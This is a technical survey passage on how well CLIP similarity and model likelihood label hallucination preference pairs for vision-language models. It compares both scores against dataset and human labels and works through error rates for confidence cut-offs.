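Existing preference datasets allow a test much closer to real labelling, because their answers already come in labelled pairs. Qiu and colleagues ran this test as part of DA-DPO, their method for weighting preference pairs during training. The 8-billion-parameter EVA-CLIP supplied the CLIP similarities, and LLaVA-1.5-7B supplied the likelihoods, summed over tokens. These are the pairwise accuracies in per cent:

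| Dataset | Scorer | Visual questions | Captions | Text in images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPO | CLIP similarity | 58.8 | 89.5 | 98.3 | 77.3 |
| BPO | Likelihood | 84.8 | 50.5 | 62.8 | 64.2 |
| VLFeedback | CLIP similarity | 58.3 | 63.5 | – | 59.0 |
| VLFeedback | Likelihood | 81.0 | 51.9 | – | 77.2 |

CLIP is ahead overall on BPO and likelihood is ahead on VLFeedback, but the two datasets contain different mixes of questions. If the overall figures are averages over all pairs, the mix can be calculated from the other columns. For VLFeedback, both scorers' results imply the same mix, 87% visual questions and 13% captions, which supports the assumption. For BPO, the results imply about 40% visual questions, 60% captions and only 0.3% questions about text in images. The 98.3% figure therefore comes from perhaps 500 pairs and hardly affects the total.

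If VLFeedback had BPO's proportions of questions and captions, likelihood's accuracy on it would be about 63.5%, almost the same as on BPO. CLIP's would be about 61%, still far below its 77.3% on BPO. The remaining difference between the datasets is in CLIP's accuracy on captions, and how each dataset's creators produced the rejected answers can explain most of it.

### Where BPO's answers come from

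*Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) pairs answers from three existing datasets with new rejected answers. The existing answer is always marked as chosen, and nobody compared the two. About 58,000 of the existing answers are detailed captions that GPT-4V wrote for ShareGPT-V, 55,000 are answers to questions about text-rich images in LLaVAR, and 54,000 come from LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images.

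Some of the rejected answers come from LLaVA itself. Pi and colleagues added random noise to the image features from LLaVA's CLIP encoder and had the model answer the question. With less usable information from the image, the model relies more on what is common in text. In one example, the probability of "bear" falls as the noise increases, while the probabilities of "person", "man" and "woman" rise and eventually exceed it.

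Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, generated the other rejected answers. It received the original answer without the image, and instructions to add objects or change details while keeping the result "common in reality". In an example from the prompt, a watch with a circular face and a black strap becomes one with a rectangular face and a brown strap. POVID, another preference dataset, combines the same two kinds of error but uses GPT-4V to write the false details, according to *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025).

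This procedure suits CLIP because a model working from noisy features can get the main subject of a picture wrong, and CLIP detects replaced objects better than other errors. CLIP also encodes the clean image, so it keeps information that the noise removes. For text-rich images, a model with noisy features may be unable to read a sign or a book title, but CLIP can recognise written words and match them to the correct answer.

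Qiu and colleagues discard any text beyond the encoder's limit, so CLIP's 89.5% agreement with the caption labels also suggests that the two captions in a pair often differ near the beginning. But the chosen and rejected captions come from different writers, and GPT-4V's style might bring its captions closer to the images in CLIP's vector space even if they are no more faithful. Scoring the same captions against unrelated images would show how much style contributes, but Qiu and colleagues do not report this test.

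### Why likelihood is at chance on captions

Only some of BPO's rejected captions are typical LLaVA outputs. If all of them were, likelihood's 50.5% would be easy to explain, because a model assigns high probability to its own wording. LLaVA wrote the captions from noisy features with a damaged image, but the scorer uses the clean one. The wrong nouns should therefore become less probable, but most of the other words would still be typical of LLaVA, while the chosen caption is in GPT-4V's style.

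Vicuna's captions differ because they are edited versions of GPT-4V's text. They resemble the planted errors in the test by Ouali and colleagues, where likelihood was right about 94% of the time for invented objects. The 50.5% may therefore be an average of two opposite results. For example, if each method produced half of the rejected captions and likelihood was right on 90% of Vicuna's, it would have to be right on 11% of the captions from noisy features. Qiu and colleagues do not report the two groups separately, so this is a guess.

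Likelihood is also close to chance on VLFeedback's captions, at 51.9%, although those answers come from a dozen different models. Length could explain both results, because summing log-probabilities penalises long answers. Suppose a chosen caption has 150 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and a rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.6. The chosen caption's tokens are more probable on average, but its sum is −75 against −60, so the rejected caption ranks higher. Detailed captions from GPT-4V would often be at this disadvantage. Qiu and colleagues also tried dividing by length, but they report only training results for that version, not its accuracy.

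Likelihood does much better on visual questions, as expected of a score that takes the question into account. Its 84.8% on BPO may be inflated, because the scorer, LLaVA-1.5, was trained partly on LLaVA-Instruct and so had probably seen many of the answers that BPO marks as chosen. But likelihood still reaches 81.0% on VLFeedback, whose answers are new model outputs, so memorised answers are probably not the main reason for its success.

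### What VLFeedback's labels reward

Both answers in a VLFeedback pair normally come from models that received the undamaged image. The rejected caption will therefore often describe the main scene correctly and get only the details wrong, which probably explains much of CLIP's fall to 63.5%.

The labels also reflect more than hallucination, because they follow GPT-4V's average rating for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. Suppose one answer gets 5, 3 and 5 on these criteria, and another gets 3, 4 and 5. The first becomes the chosen answer because its average is higher (4.33 against 4.00), even though it is less faithful. Li and colleagues also warn that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers.

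An answer's rating depends heavily on which model wrote it. GPT-4V's own answers averaged 4.70, and those of MMICL, the lowest-rated model, averaged 2.35. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the highest-rated open model, came second with 3.95. The likelihood scorer is the same LLaVA model, so if it gives its own answers high scores, it will often agree with GPT-4V even if its scores don't reflect factual accuracy.

This advantage is probably limited. If Li and colleagues sampled evenly from their 12 models, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote one of the answers in only about a sixth of the pairs. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged just 3.06, so a general preference for LLaVA's wording would also lead to some wrong choices.

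Qiu and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs selected from VLFeedback, following *mDPO* (2024), a paper on preference training that took only instructions from LLaVA-Instruct. This selection would explain why the VLFeedback results have no separate figure for text in images. If the accuracy test used the same selection, it included only about 1,300 caption pairs, too few to distinguish likelihood's 51.9% statistically from guessing.

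### Combining the two scores

DA-DPO combines the scores to estimate how difficult each pair is. It starts with the CLIP gap $c_g$ and the likelihood gap $m_g$. The two gaps have very different scales, so Qiu and colleagues convert each to a value between 0 and 1:

$$\hat c_g=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c_g-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}\right),\qquad \hat m_g=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_g-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that gap over the whole dataset, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, $\Phi$ gives the share of pairs with a smaller gap. A weighted average then combines the two values, with weights in proportion to the scorers' overall accuracies $a_c$ and $a_m$:

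$$\hat\beta=1+\frac{a_c}{a_c+a_m}\,\hat c_g+\frac{a_m}{a_c+a_m}\,\hat m_g$$

The dog pair from earlier has a CLIP gap of 0.02 and a likelihood gap of 1.4. Suppose both kinds of gap are normally distributed in the dataset, the CLIP gaps with a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the likelihood gaps with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 10. These invented values would give almost exactly the two scorers' overall accuracies on BPO.

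| Step | CLIP similarity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviations from the mean | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| Value between 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Weight | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Contribution | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Adding 1 to the contributions gives $\hat\beta\approx1.51$, so this is a pair of about average difficulty.

In the DPO loss, $\hat\beta$ multiplies the difference in implicit reward between the two answers. An easy pair with a factor near 2 starts with about twice the gradient of a hard pair with a factor near 1, but its gradient shrinks faster as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises above the rejected one's. The hard pair has the larger gradient once the difference reaches about 0.9, and more than three times the easy pair's gradient at a difference of 2.

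A mislabelled pair can look like a difficult one. If the labels on the dog answers were swapped, both gaps would be negative and $\hat\beta$ would fall to 1.16. The smaller factor would only weaken the initial push towards the hallucination. A developer would need a different rule to correct labels. A combined value of 0.5 represents an average pair rather than a tie, because the normalisation subtracts the mean. With the invented numbers, two gaps of zero would give a combined value of about 0.29.

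### How much weight each score should get

The accuracies in the table imply weights of 55% for CLIP and 45% for likelihood on BPO, but the paper lists 53% and 47% for its training runs. The difference may be due to the encoder, since the accuracies come from EVA-CLIP and the main training runs used the smaller CLIP ViT-L/14. If likelihood's accuracy was the same in both cases, a weight of 53% would correspond to a CLIP accuracy of about 72%, which is plausible for the smaller model. The difference barely matters for the dog pair, whose factor is 1.51 with either set of weights. The trained model's HalRate also changed by less than one percentage point when CLIP's weight varied between 40% and 80%.

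Weighting by accuracy gives poor scorers too much weight. A coin flip paired with a scorer that is 77.3% accurate would still receive 39% of the weight. Using the same weights for every type of question makes this worse, because likelihood keeps its 45% weight on BPO's captions, where it is no better than a coin flip.

Qiu and colleagues found a weak correlation between the two scores on both datasets, which they take as a sign that the scores capture different aspects of an answer. But a useful score and random noise would also be uncorrelated, so the accuracies by question type are better evidence. Based on those accuracies, a simple rule would be to label captions and text in images with CLIP and other visual questions with likelihood. With the mixes calculated earlier, this rule would match about 88% of BPO's labels, compared with 77% for CLIP alone, and about 79% of VLFeedback's, compared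 with 77% for likelihood alone.

Requiring both scores to agree would be less efficient than the simple rule, which keeps every pair. If the scores' errors are independent within each type of question, they would agree on about 53% of BPO's pairs and match the labels on 89% of those pairs, which is hardly more accurate than the simple rule. On captions, the requirement would discard half the pairs almost at random. Qiu and colleagues do not report how often their own combined score matches the labels.

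*DAMA* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, estimates difficulty from CLIP alone. It uses a language model to split both answers into short statements, which avoids CLIP's length limit. A softmax then converts the similarities of all the statements into shares that add up to 1, and *DAMA* subtracts the rejected answer's total share from the chosen answer's. If the similarities are plain cosines, this difference mostly reflects how many statements each answer contains. When one answer has five statements and the other has four, all with the same similarity, the difference is 0.11. When both have four, with similarities of 0.30 in one answer and 0.20 in the other, the difference is only 0.05.

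### Problems with using these labels as the standard

DA-DPO's weights come from the same labels whose difficulty the scores are supposed to assess. If a scorer can recognise GPT-4V's style in BPO, for example, it gains accuracy and therefore weight, whether or not it detects hallucinations. A developer can't measure accuracy on new answers without labels, so they would have to borrow weights from another dataset. Those weights may not transfer, since VLFeedback's accuracies would give CLIP a weight of 43% instead of 55%.

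Wrong labels also distort the measured accuracies. If a scorer picks the more faithful answer 90% of the time, but 15% of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the scorer's mistakes, its measured accuracy would be 78%. If the scorer and the labels tend to be wrong on the same pairs, the measured accuracy can instead be too high. Both problems are plausible here, since Pi and colleagues did not filter out low-quality pairs, and people agreed with GPT-4V on only 76% of a sample from VLFeedback.

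Neither dataset has human labels. Qiu and colleagues also trained on LLaVA-RLHF, which has them, but they do not report the scorers' accuracy on it. A small test in *Align²LLaVA* (2024), a paper on selecting training data, gives some reason for caution about CLIP. CLIP matched human preferences on 51.5% of 160 answer pairs, while a reward model trained on 800 other human-labelled examples reached 65.1%.

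## Comparison with human labels

In most of the tests so far, the labels came from an editing procedure, a list of annotated objects or another model. A scorer can match these labels for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. Comparing its scores with human judgements is more direct, but fewer studies do this, and they cover CLIP better than likelihood.

### Short captions

Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with human ratings on three collections of short captions. For one of them, Flickr8K-Expert, people had made 17,000 judgements on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which takes every possible pair of captions and checks whether the score and the people put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ are in the opposite order, the simplest version is

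$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A $\tau$ of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$. The published values adjust for ties, so this conversion is approximate.

CLIPScore reached a τ of 0.512 on Flickr8K-Expert, which means it put roughly 76% of pairs in the right order. It reached 0.538 on Composite and 0.344 on Flickr8K-CF, where crowd workers gave only yes-or-no judgements. All three values were higher than those of earlier metrics, even though those metrics also used human reference captions.

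These results probably overstate how well CLIP would label preference pairs. They come from comparing captions of different images, and some of the captions have nothing to do with their image. Much of CLIP's agreement with the human ratings may come from recognising those captions.

Pascal-50S is closer to preference labelling because its raters chose between two captions. It has 4,000 pairs with 48 judgements each, and the majority choice counts as correct. These are the accuracies in per cent:

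| Captions in the pair | CLIPScore | Length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct ones by people | 56.5 | 51.7 |
| Two by people, one of them wrong | 99.3 | 52.3 |
| One by a person, one by a machine | 96.4 | 63.6 |
| Two by machines | 70.4 | 49.6 |

The wrong captions in the second row describe a different picture, so they are much easier to reject than captions with one false detail. The last row most resembles preference data, and CLIPScore disagreed with the majority in about three out of ten pairs there.

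Even that row measures faithfulness only indirectly. The raters chose the candidate closer to a reference caption by another person, without seeing the image, so a caption could lose by mentioning something true that the reference left out.

### Longer answers

CLIPScore agrees much less with people on answers from vision-language models. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it in *FAITHSCORE* on 180 answers from LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Some questions asked for a description, while others were conversational or required reasoning.

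Three annotators broke the descriptive parts of each answer into atomic facts, such as "There is a motorcycle", and checked each fact against the image. Answers averaged 11.3 facts. The share of hallucinated facts determined each answer's rating, from 1 if all were hallucinated to 5 if none were. An answer got a 4 if some of its facts, but fewer than a third, were hallucinated.

The researchers' own metric, FaithScore, automates these steps. ChatGPT picks out the descriptive parts and splits them into facts, LLaVA-1.5 answers yes or no for each fact, and the score is the share of facts with a "yes". The table gives the correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100:

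| Score | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 19.8 | 16.6 | 11.7 |
| CHAIR, sign reversed | 16.8 | 19.2 | 14.8 |
| FaithScore | 48.2 | 38.4 | 47.6 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how well a straight line fits the scores and ratings, and its square is the share of variation that the line explains. That share is 4% for CLIPScore and 23% for FaithScore. CLIPScore's Kendall value of 0.117 means that it orders about 56% of pairs of answers correctly, by the rough conversion above. FaithScore's Kendall value is harder to interpret because it is higher than its Spearman value, when it would normally be lower.

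CLIPScore and CHAIR gave similar results, which Jing and colleagues take as a sign that CLIPScore is robust. But both correlations are low, and CHAIR's scores were based on only 2.4 objects per answer.

The test also put CLIP at a disadvantage. Nearly half of the clauses in the answers were interpretation rather than description, such as a remark that a boy on a skateboard is probably enjoying himself. The annotators skipped those clauses, but CLIP scored them too. CLIP also can't process the end of a long answer. Removing the interpretation and scoring the remaining sentences one by one might improve its results.

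FaithScore's advantage seems to come from checking each fact separately. LLaVA-1.5 judged 85% of the facts correctly, and the Pearson correlation rose to 58.5 when people, rather than ChatGPT, listed the facts. But the method takes about four seconds for a long answer. At that speed, scoring both answers in 180,000 pairs one at a time would take 400 hours. CLIPScore would take about 90 minutes at the speed Hessel and colleagues measured on a single consumer GPU.

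### Correcting agreement for chance

Percentages of agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's κ corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSCAN*, provide a useful example. They had a vision-language model label answers as hallucinated or faithful, and people then checked a sample of 100 answers from each of four datasets. On VQA v2, a large set of questions about photographs, the model and the people agreed on 95% of the answers, with a κ of 0.798. The paper gives only these summary figures, but the following counts reproduce them:

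| | Model: hallucinated | Model: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: hallucinated | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| People: faithful | 2 | 83 | 85 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would agree on "hallucinated" in 0.15 × 0.14 = 2.1% of cases and on "faithful" in 0.85 × 0.86 = 73.1%. Chance agreement is therefore 75.2%. With observed agreement of 95%, κ is (0.95 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752) ≈ 0.80. A labeller that called every answer faithful would agree with people 85% of the time, but its κ would be 0.

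For preference pairs, chance agreement is 50% because the order of the two answers is arbitrary, so the chance-corrected agreement is twice the raw agreement minus 1.

### How often people agree with each other

A scorer can't be expected to agree with people more consistently than they agree with each other. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human agreement. Its dataset, SHEEP, contains 18,400 answers from five vision-language models and 1,600 human-written answers with deliberate mistakes, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three annotators marked the hallucinated passages in each answer.

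Mickus and colleagues used a coefficient that fixes chance agreement at 50% to measure how well annotators agreed on whether an answer contained any hallucination. The raw agreement in the last column is calculated from that coefficient.

| Answers | Corrected agreement | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the models | 0.41 | 70.5% |
| Model answers preselected by Gemma 3 | 0.46 | 73% |
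| Deliberate mistakes by people | 0.57 | 78.5% |

This coefficient is not interchangeable with Cohen's κ. On the VQA v2 counts above, it would be 0.90 instead of 0.80.

Two people therefore disagreed on nearly 30% of randomly chosen model answers. Agreement also depended on the model. Across the two kinds of model answers, it was 0.50 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 (65% raw agreement) for Qwen3-VL.

Some of the disagreement comes from the images and questions, which were meant to provoke hallucinations and included three-legged cats and questions about things that weren't in the picture. Ordinary photographs might cause less disagreement. The definition of a hallucination also causes some disagreement. Under the guidelines, annotators had to mark factual claims that the image can't confirm, such as "Thailand" for a generic tropical beach, but accept "Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.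 They had to use their own judgement for cases between those two.

People agreed more on the deliberate mistakes, probably because the writers had to include one clear error that a reader could find by looking at the image. The 93% to 100% accuracy people reached on the planted-error tests is therefore too high a ceiling for the mistakes models make themselves.

A simple model gives a more realistic one. Suppose each annotator is right with probability $p$, for faithful and hallucinated answers alike, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree with probability

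$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Setting this to 70.5% gives a $p$ of about 82%, so even a perfect scorer would match a single annotator only that often. It would match the majority vote of three annotators about 91% of the time. Annotators' errors are probably not independent, though, because several annotators can overlook the same small object or read the guidelines in the same way.

Agreement was also imperfect in the FaithScore study. The three annotators' final ratings on the five-point scale had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.60, even though they all started from the same list of facts.

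None of these figures covers choosing between two answers. Choosing could be easier if only one answer contains an obvious error, or harder if each has a small one.

### A strong model as the judge

A strong model is the usual substitute for human labellers. In VLFeedback, people agreed with GPT-4V on 76% of a sample, or 0.52 after correcting for chance. In the *Align²LLaVA* test, CLIP's agreement with people was 51.5%, or 0.03 after the same correction. That test had 160 pairs, so CLIP's true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 59%. The two results come from different data, but GPT-4V's advantage is too large to dismiss.

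Tong and colleagues report far higher agreement between a model's labels and people. It ranged from 95% on VQA v2 to 99% on POPE, and κ ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Their judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the image, the question, a reference answer and the answer to be labelled. It then estimates the probabilities that the new answer is consistent with the reference, contradicts it or can't be verified. After averaging over several rounds, the label is "hallucinated" if

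$$\bar p_{\text{contradiction}}+\bar p_{\text{uncertain}}>\bar p_{\text{consistent}}$$

Judging an answer is much easier with a reference answer, which CLIP similarity and response likelihood don't use. If the reference answer is "no cup" and the model's answer describes a cup on the table, the judge barely needs the image. The people who checked the labels also had the reference answer, and the comparison left out ambiguous questions and faulty references. The 95–99% figure therefore shows that a model can reliably check an answer against a known correct one, but it doesn't show that a model can judge a new description equally well without one.

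The judge made mistakes even when it had a reference answer. For a question about how many pages were on a bed, it accepted the model's answer of "at least 6" when the reference was 8.

Without a reference, a model's agreement with people can be much lower. Mickus and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B label each answer as one of four specific types of error, "other" or no hallucination. They counted a label as correct if at least one of the three annotators had chosen it. Even by this lenient standard, Gemma labelled only 66% of the human-written answers correctly, and 46–57% of the model-written answers, depending on the model that wrote them.

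Gemma also found fewer hallucinations in its own answers than in those of the other models. That could be bias towards its own answers, but Gemma was by far the largest of the five models, so its answers may have been better.

### The style bias of model judges

Model judges can also respond to how an answer sounds. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to questions from MMHal-Bench, a hallucination benchmark that relies on a model judge. Using fixed rules, they changed "there is" to "there appears to be", added the opening "Based on the visual information in the image" to most answers, and ended each answer with an extra sentence that said nothing specific about the picture, such as one praising how clearly the image captured the moment.

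Three judges scored both versions with the benchmark's usual prompt:

| Judge | Original | With added style | Fewer answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 3 |

The scores rose by 0.17 to 0.20, a statistically significant increase for all three judges. The last column shows how many fewer of the 96 answers each judge flagged as hallucinated. The effect on these yes-or-no verdicts was small.

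Hedging weakened some of the underlying claims, although Liang and colleagues describe them as unchanged. "There appears to be a child" is weaker than "There is a child", so a judge could reasonably treat it as less wrong if there is no child. The SHEEP guidelines likewise told annotators not to mark the expression of uncertainty itself. The opening and the final sentence don't justify a more lenient judgement, but the experiment made all the changes together, so it can't separate the effects of hedging, stock phrases and length.

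The same bias seems to be present in VLFeedback. Among pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 15%, the answers GPT-4V preferred contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. The answers in each pair also differ in content, so hedging may not have caused the preference, but a model trained on these pairs learns from the pattern either way. After DPO on pairs labelled with these ratings, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedging expressions as before.

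CLIP similarity and response likelihood may also have style biases. The stock opening would move the useful words later in CLIP's input and lower a summed likelihood, but it could raise an averaged one. Running both scorers on the same 96 answers would be an easy way to check.

### Likelihood and the missing comparison

Likelihood has been compared directly with human labels less often than CLIP similarity has. A recent test in *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that people checked in part. The researchers collected unedited answers to the same 1,500 questions from six vision-language models. GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5 separately marked the hallucinated words. Their labels were identical for 83% of answers across the benchmark and its training data, and people reviewed the disputed cases in the rest.

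The values below are F1 scores, in per cent. F1 combines the share of flagged words that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated words that the detector finds. The first row follows from how common hallucinated words are in each model's answers.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every word | 27.0 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Token likelihood | 35.4 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
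| Qwen3.8-27B as judge | 68.0 | 47.3 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge | 78.3 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-6.1-sol as judge | 78.7 | 63.3 | 65.8 |

Token likelihood is only moderately better than flagging everything, while the judges do far better. GPT-6.1-sol had an advantage because it helped make the labels, but Gemini did about as well without having helped. Shi and colleagues chose the likelihood cut-off using LLaVA's answers, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to likelihood on the other models. Finding the exact wrong word is also harder than choosing the better of two answers.

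Tong and colleagues also tested token likelihood against their judge's labels. On answers from three models to three sets of questions, its AUROC ranged from 45% to 65%. Yes-or-no prompts about whether the answer was correct did better in eight of the nine combinations, with values from 52% to 78%. This fits earlier evidence that a model's verdict on an answer is more useful than the probability that the model would write it. But AUROC compares answers to different questions, so likelihood might do better at comparing two answers to the same question.

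Benchmarks of human-checked preference pairs, such as VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, are well suited to checking whether labels from CLIP similarity and model likelihoods agree with human labels. They are mainly used to test reward models and models acting as judges, and there seem to be no published results on them for plain CLIP similarity or response likelihood.

No published study appears to have measured how often labels that combine CLIP similarity and response likelihood match people's choices on the same pairs. The evidence for combining the scores therefore comes from tests with planted errors and from datasets whose labels came from models or from how the answers were made.

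The missing study could be small. With 500 pairs, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. A comparison between two scorers depends only on the pairs where they disagree. If they disagreed on 200 of the 500 pairs and one scorer was right on 120 of those, the difference would be statistically significant. At the 213 seconds per answer that the FaithScore annotators needed, one person could check all 1,000 answers in about 59 hours.

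## How high-confidence cut-offs are chosen

Narrow score gaps are weak evidence, so labelling methods often use only the pairs whose score gap exceeds a cut-off. A stricter cut-off should leave fewer wrong labels, but it also keeps a smaller fraction of the candidate pairs.

### The rules in use

Ouali and colleagues apply a series of cut-offs to CLIP similarities, which they multiply by 100. They first use CLIP to sort 2.9 million images into text, people, objects and scenes. Images of text have the highest similarities to their captions, so a single cut-off would keep too many of them, and the researchers remove some of them first. They then drop every caption with a similarity below 28.0, along with all long captions.

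Next, they compare the remaining captions of each image two at a time. A pair qualifies if the gap between its scores is above 2.0 and the captions have similar lengths, so that length doesn't decide the label. They keep only the qualifying pair with the widest gap for each image. This leaves about 700,000 caption pairs, roughly one for every four images. The two dog answers, at 31 and 29, would both pass the first cut-off, but their gap of 2 would fail the second.

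Another 50,000 pairs consist of answers to questions. Mistral 7B, a language model, reads the captions and writes each question with a right and a wrong answer. The researchers drop questions whose CLIP similarity to the image is below 25.0, because these are usually too general. For a picture of a market, "What is the central focus of the image?" scores 15.0 and is dropped, while a question about the type of market scores 26.7 and is kept. They then turn the question and the right answer into a caption and drop the pair if that caption scores low. The labels come from Mistral, since CLIP never compares the right answer with the wrong one.

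Keeping only the pair with the widest score gap for each image makes the 2.0 cut-off easier to pass by chance. Suppose an image has five equally faithful captions, and differences in wording give their scores a standard deviation of 1 point. Two captions chosen at random would differ by more than 2 points about 16% of the time. But five captions form ten pairs, and the widest gap among them would exceed 2 points for about 62% of such images. Developers who sample more captions per image therefore need a higher cut-off.

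In part of their analysis, Qiu and colleagues set cut-offs by percentile, keeping the top and bottom 20% of scores as high-confidence CLIP predictions. They report no error rate for these predictions. If the scores are the gaps between chosen and rejected answers, the bottom 20% are probably pairs in which CLIP scores the rejected answer higher, so these high-confidence predictions would disagree with the preference labels.

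The simplest cut-off is a score difference of zero. In the self-improvement method that averages CLIP similarity over sentences, Deng and colleagues swap the labels whenever the rejected description scores higher than the preferred one. This keeps all 100,000 pairs, but CLIP's ranking alone then determines the final labels. They found that discarding the pairs where CLIP disagreed with the original label improved the trained model, and that swapping the labels improved it further.

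Swapping the labels that CLIP disagrees with helps only if CLIP is more accurate than the original labels. Suppose the original labels are right 80% of the time and CLIP 75%, with independent errors. They agree on 65% of pairs, and only about 8% of those labels are wrong. On the other 35%, CLIP is right just 43% of the time, so swapping would introduce more errors than it fixed.

Some rules exclude the pairs with the widest likelihood gaps instead of selecting them. In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) create pairs by giving LLaVA-1.5 enhanced and degraded versions of an image. They use the reference model to measure the likelihood gap between the two answers and keep the pairs between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, because they consider extreme gaps less useful for training. They also require both answers to have a perplexity below 2.50. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's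 tokens are on average, and a high value can indicate garbled text. Together, the rules keep 5,446 of 5,733 pairs.

After filtering, the pairs' likelihood gaps range only from −0.174 to 0.208. These must be per-token averages, because the mean perplexities of 1.76 and 1.79 imply the reported mean gap of 0.017. If the gaps are roughly normal, the model assigns the chosen answer a higher likelihood in only about 57% of pairs. The filter removes outliers but does little to show whether the labels are right.

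*Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) tests twelve hallucination detectors on objects mentioned in image descriptions. For each detector and model, the cut-off is the 90th percentile of the scores given to real objects in a calibration set, which wrongly flags 10% of those objects. Unlike the CLIP rules, this method fixes the false-positive rate in advance.

### Changing the scorer or the data

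The strictness of a fixed cut-off depends on the scorer's scale. Two encoders can rank the same captions identically but give them different cosines, so 28.0 may be strict for one and lenient for the other. Ouali and colleagues tried four encoders and got the worst training results with OpenAI's ViT-L/14. They do not report whether they adjusted the cut-offs, so part of the difference could come from using 28.0 and 2.0 on the wrong scale.

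A percentile cut-off avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking of the scores. But it always keeps the same share of examples, even if the scorer is no better than chance on the new data.

The table illustrates both problems with two invented datasets. In each, the gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The means are set so that CLIP's accuracy is 77.3% in one dataset and 63.5% in the other. These are its accuracies on all of BPO and on VLFeedback's captions, assuming that those datasets' labels are correct. The new labels come from CLIP, and a pair passes if its gap exceeds the cut-off in either direction.

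| Cut-off | BPO: retained | BPO: wrong | VLFeedback captions: retained | VLFeedback captions: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 37% |
| 1 | 70% | 15% | 64% | 31% |
| 2 | 44% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| 3 | 24% | 5% | 16% | 21% |
| 4 | 11% | 3% | 6% | 16% |

At a cut-off of 2, the error rate is nearly three times as high on the second dataset, although the retained share falls only from 44% to 35%. A percentile rule that keeps the widest 24% of gaps does no better. It gives 5% wrong labels on the first dataset and about 23% on the second, and this difference could not be detected from the scores alone.

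CLIP is far more accurate on BPO's captions than on its visual questions, so a single cut-off for the whole dataset probably gives the two groups very different error rates. Separate cut-offs for each group would be safer, though each would need its own check.

Even when the cut-off is recalibrated for every model to keep the false-alarm rate fixed, a larger share of flags is wrong for models that hallucinate less. Hsu and colleagues' rule flags 10% of real objects, whichever model wrote the description. Of the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentions, 28.2% are hallucinated, compared with 6.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Lookback Lens, a detector that uses attention patterns, catches 54% of LLaVA's hallucinations and 64% of Qwen's. By these figures, about 32% of its flags on LLaVA's objects would be wrong, and about 69% on Qwen's.

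The 10% also applies only to the kind of mention used for calibration. Depending on the model, a detector based on token likelihood flagged 16–29% of mentions that don't claim the object is there, such as "people" in "a bench for people to sit on".

### Checking a cut-off against human labels

The only direct way to find the error rate is to have people label some of the retained pairs, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If people find two wrong labels among 40 pairs, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be higher.

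The standard one-sided 95% upper bound is the highest error rate at which a result this good or better would still occur at least 5% of the time. For $k$ errors in $n$ pairs, it is the value of $R$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}R^i(1-R)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The upper bound on the error rate is about 15% for two errors in 40 pairs. With the same observed rate of 5%, the bound falls to 8.3% for 10 errors in 200 pairs and 6.9% for 25 errors in 500.

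To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, people must check 59 pairs and find no errors, because $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$. If they find one error, they need a total of 93 pairs, and if they find two, 124. Using small samples also means rejecting many good cut-offs. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 59 has no errors only about 30% of the time. A sample of 500 can contain up to 16 errors and still pass, so a cut-off with a 2% error rate would almost always pass.

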